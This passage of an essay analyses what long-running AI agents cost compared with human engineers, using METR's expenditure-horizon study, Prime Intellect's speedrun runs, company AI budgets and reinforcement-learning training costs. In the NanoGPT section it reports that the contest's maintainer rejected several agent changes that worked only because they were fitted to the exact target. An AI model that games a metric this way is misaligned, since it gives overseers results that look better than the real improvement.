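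Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) examines a separate argument by Ord that costs might keep rising because of how developers train models. Reinforcement learning often improves a model by teaching it to make good use of longer outputs, which the user has to pay for every time. Ord compared two charts of OpenAI's o1 on a mathematics test. A hundredfold increase in inference raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in training raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from a hundred times more inference would take 10,000 times more training.

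Epoch AI accepts that the gains often come from longer outputs, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, and the slopes come from a few data points for a model whose developers had little reason to economize on this kind of training. In later, smaller-scale research, a better training method more than doubled the slope.

A high cost at launch may also be temporary. All the models in Ord's comparison were at the frontier when they came out, and Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At that pace, o3's $350 an hour would fall to the engineer's $120 in about six to eight months, even if the original estimate was right. The decline could slow, because very small models may never make capable agents and models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle. But the cost ratio at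 the frontier would have to rise quickly for the time between a model's launch and its cost matching a human's to keep growing.

### Extending the trend to tasks of several weeks

An 80-hour task is 40 times as long as a two-hour one, so even a slow rise in the cost ratio could add up. Suppose tokens for one attempt cost 3% of the human price on a two-hour task, and the ratio grows as a power of task length:

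*cost ratio = 3% × (task length / 2 hours)^g*

When *g* is zero, the agent's bill and the human's grow at the same rate.

| *g* | Increase in agent's bill when task length doubles | Cost ratio at 80 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 times | 3% |
| 0.25 | 2.4 times | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 times | 19% |
| 0.95 | 3.9 times | 100% |

Tokens alone would cost as much as the engineer at 80 hours only if the token bill grew almost as fast as the square of task length. The cost of re-reading context grows that fast only without compaction. In the running example, the $500 attempt is about 4% of the engineer's $12,000, close to the reply's 3% for much shorter tasks. The ratio was lower, at 0.2% to 2%, in the MirrorCode run that rebuilt gotree.

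The comparison holds only if the model can complete the 80-hour task. The flat trend comes from comparing different models, each on tasks near its own horizon. When one model attempts longer tasks, its relative cost can rise much faster. On Ord's figures, GPT-5's hourly cost grew ninefold between 45-minute and two-hour tasks, which corresponds to a *g* of about 2.3. Ord's warning therefore applies to a buyer who uses today's model on tasks far beyond its horizon, even though the reply is probably right that the ratio at the frontier has not been rising.

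The length of task a buyer can afford to give a model depends on how much extra spending extends the model's horizon. Greenblatt guesses that in work that is easy to check, spending eight times as much might double the horizon. Each doubling would then multiply the ratio of agent cost to human cost by four, because the human cost would only double. A ratio that started at 3% would rise to 12% after one doubling, 48% after two, and almost twice the human cost after three. On this pattern, a model with a one-week horizon could handle four-week tasks for about half the cost of an engineer, not counting supervision. The eightfold figure is only an illustration, and in other kinds of work extra spending might barely extend the horizon.

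The extrapolation to several weeks looks safest for software tasks that are easy to check. Greenblatt reported in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that by April 2026 agents could often complete very large tasks of this kind. Greenblatt also expected fairly simple harness improvements to make agents significantly more useful than the systems then in wide use.

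The ratio could rise sooner for less clearly defined work. A reader of Greenblatt's earlier post objected that an engineer who knows the product and its users can rule out many wrong approaches immediately, while an agent without that knowledge has to use tokens exploring them. A wrong approach might waste a few dollars on a two-hour task, but on a two-week task it could waste several days of work and require an engineer to find where the agent went wrong.

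METR's tasks are mostly tidy, so they can't be used to determine how common such failures are. Its newer expenditure horizon compares agents and people given the same budget, but the early results cover a single research problem. A better test would use the same messy projects of 40 to 200 hours for agents and engineers, with the agents instructed to economize, and would count failed attempts and supervision time as well as tokens. At $150 an hour, paying three engineers to each do ten projects averaging 100 hours would cost $450,000.

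## Finding the budget at which a human becomes cheaper

Some long tasks have no definite end. An engineer trying to make a program run faster can nearly always look for another improvement, and stops when the next one would cost more than it is worth. Cost per success doesn't suit this kind of work, because somebody has to set a target for success, and the result can depend on the target they choose. In a July 2026 study by METR, the best agent made a program for training a language model about 1.5% faster. That would be a success if the target were 1%, but a failure if it were 2%, which would make the agent's cost per success infinite.

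The study instead compares what an agent and a person would each achieve with the same money. METR defines the expenditure horizon as the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well:

*expenditure horizon = the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)*

Here *x* is the amount spent, *s_A(x)* is the agent's score for that amount and *s_H(x)* is the person's. The budget should include other compute, such as the machines that run experiments.

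On a chart of improvement against spending, the agent's curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens. The person's line climbs more slowly but keeps rising, and eventually crosses the agent's curve. The budget at which they cross is the expenditure horizon. A buyer with a larger budget would get more improvement from a person.

### What a 1% speedup costs a person

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR notes that developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2, have adopted Muon, a training method invented for the speedrun.

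To estimate the cost of human effort, METR asked two prolific contributors how long they had spent on six of their records. They reported a total of 142 hours for a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 also estimated the effort behind each record from the code and related discussion. Its estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%, but its total for the six records with reported times was too low by a factor of about 1.6. Correcting for this gives 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which the study rounds to $2,500.

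The price of a 1% speedup stayed surprisingly steady as the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. Before 2025, it had been only about $200, because contributors were mostly adopting ideas other researchers had already developed.

The $2,500 figure could easily be too low. It leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor reported spending over a year on thinking and talking about ideas. That is 28 hours for each of the contributor's 18 records, compared with the 24 hours per record counted from the interviews. If other contributors did as much background work, the true price would be more than twice as high. The estimate also leaves out computing costs, but the two contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on these across all their records.

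### What the agents found

METR then ran six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, starting from the 78th record of 85.56 seconds. Each run had 32 H100 chips and could last up to five days and cost up to about $10,000. Experiments made up roughly 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. At that share, tokens would account for about $1,000 to $3,000 of a $10,000 run, and an estimate based on tokens alone would be too low by a factor of three to ten.

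Training times vary slightly even when the code stays the same. An agent that tests hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest will therefore keep some that were fast only by chance. METR re-ran every apparent improvement at least 40 times, and the gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300.

| | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup after re-testing | about 1.5% | about 1% |
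| Expenditure horizon | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Share of the speedup that the contest's maintainer would accept | 60% | 50% |
| Human price of the acceptable part | $2,250 | $1,250 |

A horizon of $3,300 equals 22 hours of an engineer's work. Spending the full $10,000 on Opus 4.8 was a bad deal because a person could have achieved the same 1.5% for about $3,750. These amounts are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labor that had gone into the speedrun.

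The maintainer rejected several changes that worked only because they were fitted to the exact target, such as freezing part of the model near the end of training. The maintainer called most of the rest "mostly fiddling with knobs" but praised GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data.

The horizons depend heavily on the assumed human price. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 at a human price of $1,000 per 1%, and rises to $14,400 at $10,000 per 1%. If background thinking doubles the human price to $5,000, its horizon is probably about $7,000.

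### Why a second run finds less

An agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget might seem likely to win with $10,000 too, if a buyer simply runs it ten times. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why it may not. They compare the possible improvements to apples on a tree. The agent is a cheap robot that picks quickly but reaches only the low branches, and a person picks slowly but can reach the whole tree. After a buyer spends *x_H* on people and *x_A* on agents,

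*share of apples left = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)*

Here λ is the share of apples the agent can reach, and *r_H* and *r_A* are the rates per dollar at which people and agents find apples. Spending on the agent shrinks only the first term, which covers the low apples, so an agent working alone can never pick more than a share λ of all the apples.

Suppose a company wants to speed up its database software. There are 100 equally valuable improvements to find, and an agent can find 20 of them. Each $1,000 of human work finds about 2% of those that remain. Each $1,000 spent on the agent finds about 39% of those that remain within its reach. (In the formula, λ is 0.2, *r_H* is 0.02 and *r_A* is 0.5, with spending in thousands of dollars.)

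| Budget | Found by the agent alone | Found by engineers alone | Found by the agent first, then engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 7.9 |
| $5,000 | 18.4 | 9.5 | 19.0 |
| $11,100 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 28.3 |
| $20,000 | 20.0 | 33.0 | 40.0 |

The expenditure horizon is $11,100, but the agent finds 18.4 improvements with its first $5,000 and only 1.5 more with a second $5,000. Engineers who took over after the first run would find 7.8 with that second $5,000. They would be ahead of the agent from the first dollar spent, so the second agent run has an expenditure horizon of zero.

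In this model, an agent's horizon also depends on who has already worked on the problem. Human work removes low and high apples in equal proportion, which leaves the agent's chances relative to a person unchanged. Earlier agents remove only the low ones, which lowers those chances. The NanoGPT study may therefore have been slightly unfair to agents, because another AI system had contributed one of the records just before the study's starting point.

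The split between low and high branches is a simplification. An engineer can help the agent reach a little higher by suggesting an idea it would never have had and leaving it to test the idea. A new model can also find improvements that its predecessor missed. Cunningham and Shetty expect each release to bring a burst of progress that then fades. On this kind of work, a buyer might get more from three days with a new model than from three more weeks with an old one.

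### When to switch from the agent to a person

A buyer who waits until the expenditure horizon to switch has waited too long. The time to switch is when the next dollar would find more improvements if it went to a person, and Cunningham and Shetty derive that point:

*switching point = (1/r_A) × ln(λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H))*

In the database example, it comes at $3,580. By then the agent has found 16.7 improvements, which would have cost $9,120 in human labor. The difference, about $5,530, is what METR calls the cost saving. More generally,

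*cost saving = the largest value of (human cost of matching the agent's score at x) − x*

The cost saving is more useful than the horizon to a company deciding whether to use an agent at all, and it is also more sensitive to wasted experiments. The NanoGPT harness gave agents constant access to 32 chips, and METR thinks they ran many experiments inefficiently. Cheaper experiments would barely have changed the horizons, because even if an agent's work were free, its horizon couldn't exceed the cost of having humans find everything it found. For Opus 4.8, that limit is about $3,750.

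However, the saving could change a great deal. Suppose an agent finds a 1.3% speedup after spending $3,000, then finds nothing more. At $2,500 per 1%, its horizon is $3,250 and its cost saving is $250. If a better harness finds the same speedup for $500, the horizon is still $3,250 but the saving is $2,750.

### Results with newer models

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. It also quotes Anthropic's figure that Opus 5 needs 26% fewer steps than its predecessor for similar results. In the apple-picking model, fewer steps mean faster picking, which increases the cost saving. For the horizon to be much longer, newer models would have to find improvements that older ones couldn't find at any budget.

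Some evidence suggests they can. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, covers 153 runs by 18 models on another track of the speedrun. On this track, contestants try to reach the target in the fewest training steps and can change only the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model as it learns) and related settings. The agents had eight H200 chips each and no internet access. They started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, and the best human entry took 2,600.

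| Model | Best result | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 steps | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 steps | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,018 steps | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 steps | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 steps | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 closed 41% of the gap on its first day and about the same amount over the following week. Progress slowed, but the run was still producing gains after several days. A longer run doesn't fully explain its lead, since it also had the best result after 24 hours.

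Prime Intellect, which trains models and sells computing power, gave no dollar costs, but the cost of Fable 5's run can be estimated. The run used about 1,670 chip-hours, which would have cost $3,340 at an assumed $2 an hour. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that it also used 800 million tokens, of which 1.1 million were output. If nearly all the rest came from the cache, the tokens would have cost about $850 at flagship prices of $1 per million for cached text and $50 per million for output. The total is about $4,200, and computers account for 80% of it, similar to their share in the earlier study.

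The cost of a person doing the same work is much harder to estimate. Fable 5 cut the number of steps by 17%. At $2,500 per 1%, that would have taken about $43,000 of human labor, ten times the cost of the run. But this track was newer, and its easy improvements may not have run out. At $200 per 1%, the rate in the original speedrun's early days, a person would have done it for $3,400, slightly less than the agent. The agent's cost also excludes the runs that Prime Intellect dropped, since it usually started at least three per model and continued only the most promising one.

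No run on this track produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found similar ideas, and the better ones tested them more carefully. Fable 5, for example, tried pairs of changes that made things worse separately but helped together. The best models did find more of the easier improvements than older models had.

An earlier project cost much more. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how agents using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 ran about 10,000 experiments in two weeks, using 14,000 chip-hours and 23.9 billion tokens. At $2 per chip-hour and the running example's average of 70 cents per million tokens, that comes to about $45,000. The best result beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps by 60 steps, or 2%.

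The experiments may have cost less than that price, because the agents used chips that would otherwise have been idle. A company that had to take the chips away from its own researchers should count the full price or more. The agents also had much human help. People intervened about 100 times, often just to check on progress, and the agents relied heavily on ideas that other contestants had published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents failed to improve on the baseline.

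### People and agents working together

An expenditure horizon for an agent working alone doesn't measure how much a researcher gains by using one. If people use agents sensibly, a team of both should do better than either alone at any budget, but in practice it may not. METR cites an earlier experiment in which people did worse with AI than without it.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a November 2026 pilot of mixed teams, in which participants spent eight hours speeding up a script that trains a model, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $540, so Fable 5 is the cheaper choice if its tokens and experiments cost less than $540 more than those of Opus 4.6. Since every participant had an AI model, the pilot doesn't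 show how either group would compare with people working alone.

### How far the NanoGPT results apply

Results from the speedrun may not carry over to other work, because its changes are unusually easy to test. A training run takes less than two minutes, and a single number shows whether a change helped. In other research, one test can cost thousands or even millions of dollars, so cheaper labor may save a much smaller share of the total. If a project needs 20 experiments at $10,000 each, replacing $12,000 of an engineer's time with $500 of tokens lowers the total cost by only about 5%. If the agent chooses its experiments slightly less well and needs 22, the project costs more than it would have with the engineer.

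The method also works best when progress is steady enough for a human price per 1% to be meaningful. Even on NanoGPT, progress later stopped being steady. In October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) described a change that cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, a bigger improvement than all the others since the start of 2025 combined. At $2,500 for each 1% cut from the remaining time, that one idea would have been worth about $440,000, more than the estimated cost of all human work on the speedrun up to April. The average price of a small improvement is almost irrelevant when an agent or person finds an idea like that.

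Training data can distort the results in the other direction. When METR started agents from a 2024 record, Opus 4.7 openly applied later improvements that it remembered. METR started the main runs from a recent record to avoid this, and none of the models showed knowledge of later records when asked. But a developer may have trained its models on the speedrun itself, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it did.

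### When agents win at every budget

If the agent does better than a person at every budget, the curves never cross and the expenditure horizon has no finite value. In the database example, this would happen if the agent could make all 100 improvements. The cost saving would also have no upper limit, because the agent would save more money the longer it worked.

The horizon becomes unreliable even before that. When the two curves are almost parallel, a small error in either one can move the crossing by thousands of dollars. METR suggests comparing the costs of reaching the same score instead, which works whether or not the curves cross. If the database agent could find every improvement, each $1,000 spent on it would replace $25,000 of the engineers' work, whether the company wanted five improvements or 50.

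## Whether high bills weaken the incentive to build longer-running agents

METR's budgets were for a single problem, but companies pay for every agent their staff start, and in 2026 some companies' agent bills grew as large as their payroll. If buyers respond by refusing long runs, developers will have less reason to build agents that can work for that long.

### Companies that spent more than they planned

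In April 2026, Nvidia vice president Bryan Catanzaro said that compute for the company's applied deep learning team cost far more than the team's employees, according to Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026). Compute includes the chips such a team uses to train and test neural networks, so the comparison covers much more than agents' tokens.

Some other bills were mostly for AI models. According to *What Happens When AI Costs More Than Workers?* (Ashford and Neidel), the four-person startup Swan AI spent $113,000 in one month. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reports that some individual users ran up more than $150,000 a month.

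Uber's case is the best documented. The company ranked its engineers by how much they used AI tools, and a few months into 2026 it had used up its AI budget for the whole year. Bratton (2026) reported in *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets* that Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, was "back to the drawing board". Part of the problem was a bad forecast. Willison (2026) wrote in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents would become.

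Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool. Willison calculates that an engineer using two tools could still spend $36,000 a year, or about 11% of the median pay package for Uber's US engineers. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that by August, the company had quadrupled the number of employees using the most advanced AI tools and lowered its cost per token. Uber improved prompt caching, changed the default model and showed engineers what they were spending per hour. Naga wrote that costs had fallen as adoption grew, but did not say whether Uber was using more computing in total.

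Among other companies, Meta and AT&T limited AI use and Amazon dropped its leaderboard, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"* (张) reports that Databricks set no limit for its engineers, while a growing number of companies moved simple work to cheaper models. Accenture began paying $29 a month per person toward Claude from central funds and charging the rest to projects, according to *Our AI agent experience*, an opinion piece by Cohen and Joe Mohen (2026). Accenture denies that the $29 is a firm limit.

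The table compares some of these amounts with the $26,000 monthly cost of an engineer at $150 an hour. The third row comes from an index by the payments company Ramp, cited in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026).

| | Monthly spending per person | Share of an engineer's month |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest individual users | over $150,000 | over 570% |
| Swan AI | $28,250 | 109% |
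| Heaviest-spending companies in Ramp's index | $7,500 | 29% |
| Uber's limit, with two tools | $3,000 | 12% |
| Some Microsoft engineers, on Claude Code alone | $500–2,000 | 2–8% |
| Accenture's central funding for Claude | $29 | 0.1% |

Total spending kept growing despite these limits. Rogelberg cites a brief from the consultancy Bain, which found that token costs halved between December 2024 and 2025 while the number of tokens companies used grew by 450%. Together, those changes multiply the bill by 2.75. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier.

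### How cheap tasks add up to a large bill

A team's token bill depends on how much work its agents do as well as on the price of that work:

*token bill / payroll = (hours of human work agents do per staff hour) × (token cost per hour of human work / wage)*

In the running example, the 80-hour project uses $660 of tokens with checkpoints, or $8.25 per hour of human work, which is 5.5% of the engineer's wage. At that rate, the token bill exceeds the payroll once agents do more than 18 hours of human work for every hour the staff work. The company would then spend about twice as much as before and get extra work equal to about 18 times what the staff do.

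Swan AI's $113,000 would pay for 171 projects like the example, as much work as 79 engineers do in a month. Few teams could supervise that much work. At 18 hours of supervision and review each, the projects would take about 3,080 hours of human time, and four people working full time have about 690 hours a month. They could supervise 38 projects, which would use about $25,000 of tokens. A bill of $113,000 could mean that the agents did a great deal of work with little supervision, or that they used several times as many tokens per project. The token cost of each project has gone up only in the second case, though in the first, work that nobody checks may be worth less.

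Per-employee spending limits mainly affect people who run agents for a long time. Cohen estimates that a typical office worker uses about $6 of tokens a month, while one attempt at the 80-hour task costs 80 times as much. Accenture found that fewer than 10% of users and workflows account for the vast majority of the bill in nearly every deployment it examined. Uber's monthly limit of $1,500 per tool would cover two 80-hour projects a month with each tool, but not a run like Carlini's $20,000 compiler, which would use up one tool's allowance for 13 months. An employer that wants long runs would do better to budget for them by project, because the value of a project like the compiler has little to do with how many people started the agents.

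### When it makes sense to pay more than the wage

The wage stops being the limit when nobody suitable can do the work in time. A more general limit is

*most a buyer should pay = the smaller of (value of the result) and (human price + cost of waiting for the human)*

Suppose an engineer would finish the 80-hour project in ten working days and an agent would finish it in two. If each day of delay costs the company $2,000 in lost sales, the engineer's extra eight days cost $16,000 on top of the engineer's $12,000 price. The company should therefore be willing to pay up to $28,000 for the agent, 2.3 times the engineer's price, provided the result is worth that much.

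When experts are scarce, an hour of their time can be worth far more to a company than their hourly wage. A company with one database specialist can't buy 80 more hours of that person's time, so a new project for the specialist delays another. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), reports in *The Work Now Within Reach* that the company's research teams use agents to fix infrastructure problems that once needed specialist support. Outside specialists can also charge much more than an engineer's hourly cost. Cohen describes a company that was quoted $60,000 for a website. Three employees who had never built a website made it in three days with agents, using a few hundred dollars of tokens. Even at $150 an hour, their 72 hours of work would have cost $10,800.

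Some work has no human price. Friar also reports that one of OpenAI's internal models solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which had been open for about 90 years. No employer could have hired someone to deliver that proof by a certain date. The second term in the formula therefore drops out, and only the result's value limits what to pay.

An engineer's wage can also overstate what a company would pay for an agent's work. If a set of software tests is worth $5,000 to a company, it won't pay an engineer $12,000 to write them, but it might pay $3,360 for an agent and its supervision. Work like this adds to demand for agents without replacing anyone.

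### When buyers turn down a cheap agent

Low cost doesn't help if the buyer can't tell what the work is worth. Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that it was very hard to connect the company's AI use to more useful features for customers. Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman called concern over costs the fairest criticism of AI so far. Agents that write code at a twentieth of the human price can still waste money if the company doesn't need more code.

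The buyer also has to pay for any damage. An agent that costs $3,360 saves $8,640 on the 80-hour project. If using it adds a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, the expected loss of $10,000 is larger than the saving. A company that sells medical or financial software could easily face a loss of that size, and can't recover much of it from the model's developer if the contract limits the developer's liability.

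Some results are nearly impossible to check, even when they are cheap to produce. Cohen's company asked an AI system to reformat slides for a board meeting about an acquisition, and the system also suggested lowering the offer price by 40%. The company checked the reasoning and lowered its bid. Whether this was good advice depends on how the seller responds and what the business turns out to be worth, which no test can establish beforehand. A two-week run that produces a business strategy has the same problem on a larger scale, so developers could make such runs much cheaper and still find few buyers.

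### Training costs and running costs

A developer pays to train a model once, but someone pays for inference every time the model works. Spread over all its uses, the cost of one use is

*cost per use = training cost / number of uses + inference cost per use*

A developer with many customers can justify an expensive training run that makes each use slightly cheaper, because the training cost is spread over all those uses. The cost of extra inference per use doesn't fall when more people use the model.

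In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord argues that this trade is getting worse. Besides the comparison of o1's charts that Epoch AI disputed, the essay cites evidence from the launch of o3, where increasing reinforcement learning 10,000-fold raised the score on a mathematics test from about 26% to 88%. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times as much reinforcement learning helps about as much as three times as many tokens per answer.

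Scaling up reinforcement learning was good value at first because it used so little compute. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase between o1 and o3 raised total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. xAI suggested that Grok 4 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. From there, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply total training cost by 5.5.

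Suppose a model's inference will cost $2 billion over its lifetime. Raising spending on reinforcement learning from $10 million to $100 million adds $90 million, while getting the same benefit by tripling the tokens used in inference adds $4 billion. Raising reinforcement learning from $1 billion to $10 billion adds $9 billion, so tripling the tokens is cheaper unless lifetime inference would cost more than $4.5 billion. Ord concluded that one more cheap jump beyond GPT-5 was possible, and that further gains would have to come mostly from inference.

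Epoch AI pointed out that reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of inference, including many of METR's. This matters more for long-running agents than how steeply a mathematics score rises. If a model can't keep a project on track for a week, tripling its tokens may only prolong the failed run. Epoch AI noted that since o3, developers had put much of their effort into new kinds of work instead of pushing mathematics and coding as far as possible.

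Progress since Ord's essay has been faster than its conclusion suggests. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours, and a year later Faisal reported horizons of a working week. The developers haven't published how much reinforcement learning that took, so the gain could have come from the last cheap increase in such training, better methods or much higher spending.

### What it costs to train on week-long tasks

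Reinforcement learning gets expensive on long tasks because the model has to attempt them thousands of times, and each attempt may reveal only whether it succeeded. If the only test comes at the end, an attempt at an 80-hour task gives the developer as much feedback as an attempt at a five-minute task.

*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of one training run. The run trained Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, on 90 tasks in simulated apps. The model attempted each task 32 times in each of 90 rounds, for 259,200 attempts in all. An attempt succeeded only if it passed every test. The average attempt took about 43 steps and 13,000 tokens, and the whole run took 42 hours on 64 chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $5,400, or about two cents per attempt.

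The many attempts per task serve a purpose. This method learns by comparing attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from a group that all succeeded or all failed. If each of *n* attempts succeeds independently with probability *p*,

*chance that a group is useful = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ*

On a task that the model solves 1% of the time, a group of 32 attempts is useful 27% of the time, and a group of eight only 8% of the time. In the experiment, cutting the group size from 32 to eight lowered the final score from 79.5 to 63.1, but it also cut the total number of attempts by three-quarters.

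Suppose a developer makes the same number of attempts at tasks that would take a person a working week. In the running example, an attempt at an 80-hour task costs $500, so an attempt at a 40-hour task costs $250. The table gives the inference bill at list prices. The last column assumes ten times as many attempts, because a leading developer would probably train on far more than 90 tasks.

| Human time per task | Cost per attempt | 259,200 attempts | 2.6 million attempts |
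|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $12.50 | $3.2 million | $32 million |
| 40 hours | $250 | $65 million | $650 million |
| 160 hours | $1,000 | $260 million | $2.6 billion |

At a 1% success rate, the developer would spend about $29,000 on week-long attempts for each group the model learned anything from. The table excludes the cost of updating the model, writing the tasks and running experiments. If each attempt also needed $1,000 of experiments, as machine-learning research easily could, the $65 million bill would rise to about $324 million.

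These are large sums for a university but manageable for a leading developer. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. That is about $62 million a day, so the basic $65 million bill is about one day's compute. The cost to the developer also depends on how busy its chips are. If customers are waiting to use them, every attempt displaces tokens that the developer could have sold at list price, but if chips are idle, the attempts cost little more than electricity.

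Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. If a week-long task takes an agent 12 hours and each training round has to finish before the next begins, 90 rounds take 45 days. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *KLong* when they trained an agent to reproduce machine-learning research. A full attempt could take more than 12 hours, which they considered infeasible for ordinary reinforcement learning, so they started with short time limits and raised them in stages.

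This raised the agent's score by 6.7 points, but an earlier stage, in which the agent learned to imitate thousands of long runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, had already raised it by 17.3. The final score of 62.6 was below Claude Sonnet 4.5's 69.8 but above that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model about nine times as large. The gains also carried over to other benchmarks, including software repair. Imitation avoids much of the cost of trial and error, but it requires that someone else has already built a model that can do the work.

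Several other methods reduce the cost of each lesson:

- **Shorter attempts at first.** *Long-MDR* (2026) gives a research agent a small allowance of tool calls and expands it to 75 as the agent improves. Early in training, long attempts often continued well after the agent had lost the right direction.
- **One attempt per task.** Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, update the model while other attempts are still running, so training doesn't have to wait for a whole group to finish.
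- **Retrying only the part that went wrong.** *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) restarts failed attempts from the point where they went off course. On the shorter tasks this made each training step 1.6 to 2.4 times as long, because of the extra grading, but on tasks of about 33 steps it was 11% faster than the standard method.

None of these experiments used tasks close to a week of human work, so how much the methods would save on week-long tasks is a guess. Training on two-hour segments, each with its own tests, would cut the $65 million bill to about $3 million, but it might not teach an agent to notice when a decision early in the week has made later work impossible.

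### How long a capability stays too expensive

If a new capability costs more than a person at launch, developers can expect the price to fall. Suppose it first costs *k* times the human price and its price falls *r*-fold a year. After *t* years, the cost ratio is *k / rᵗ*. The agent costs the same as a person when this equals 1, which gives

*delay in years = log k / log r*

| Cost at launch, relative to a person | Price halves each year | Falls 5-fold a year | Falls 10-fold a year |
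|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 year | 5 months | 4 months |
| 4 times | 2 years | 10 months | 7 months |
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 17 months | 1 year |
| 100 times | 6.6 years | 2.9 years | 2 years |

Epoch AI estimates that the price falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In its example, an agent can copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000 at first, $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. If a person would charge $5,000, the agent matches that price after a one-year delay. The delay grows with the logarithm of *k*, so a launch price ten times what a person would charge adds only 12 to 17 months at these rates.

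Supervision and experiments don't get cheaper at the same rate as tokens. If they take up a fixed share *f* of the human price, token costs have to fit within the remaining 1 − *f*, and the delay becomes *log(k / (1 − f)) / log r*, where *k* now covers tokens alone. In the running example, *f* is 22.5%, which lengthens the delay from 17 months to 19 when *k* is 10 and prices fall 5-fold a year. If supervision costs as much as the person would, the agent remains more expensive however far token prices fall.

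Ord predicted that the delay would grow as each new capability became more expensive relative to people. If *k* rises *g*-fold a year, each year of progress adds *log g / log r* years to the delay. When *g* equals *r*, affordable capabilities advance half as fast as the best ones. Horizons that double every 3.6 months would then double every 7.2 months for buyers who won't pay more than the human price. This would seriously slow sales, but affordable horizons would still grow about threefold a year. For tidy software tasks, the frontier cost ratio *k* seems to be well below 1 and not rising, so there is no delay.

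### The case for holding back

A developer's strongest reason to hold back on longer-running agents is that its chips have other uses. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing calls the market for compute "intensely competitive". Anthropic's main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also need chips for their own AI products. A developer that spends $650 million on week-long training attempts may be giving up the same amount in sales to customers who want answers in seconds.

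Waiting may also be cheaper than going first. Suppose a developer trains an agent for month-long research projects, and each project costs ten times what a human would charge. By the time prices have fallen far enough, 12 to 17 months later, rivals may have trained their own agents by imitating it, as Liu and colleagues did with Claude. The first developer would have paid for all the trial and error and might sell very little before the competition arrived.

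Weak demand would make this worse. Buyers have capped the heaviest users, and many companies can't show what they have gained. But developers have promised to pay for enormous amounts of computing. Tully counts $630 billion of Anthropic's contracts, 70% of which (about $441 billion) it cannot cancel, so the company needs work that earns money soon. Friar writes that OpenAI weighs its investments by how much demand they would meet, how soon they could be used and whether they would earn back their cost. A developer applying that standard might put most of its chips into fast, short tasks and delay month-long agents until they are cheaper.

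### The case for building them anyway

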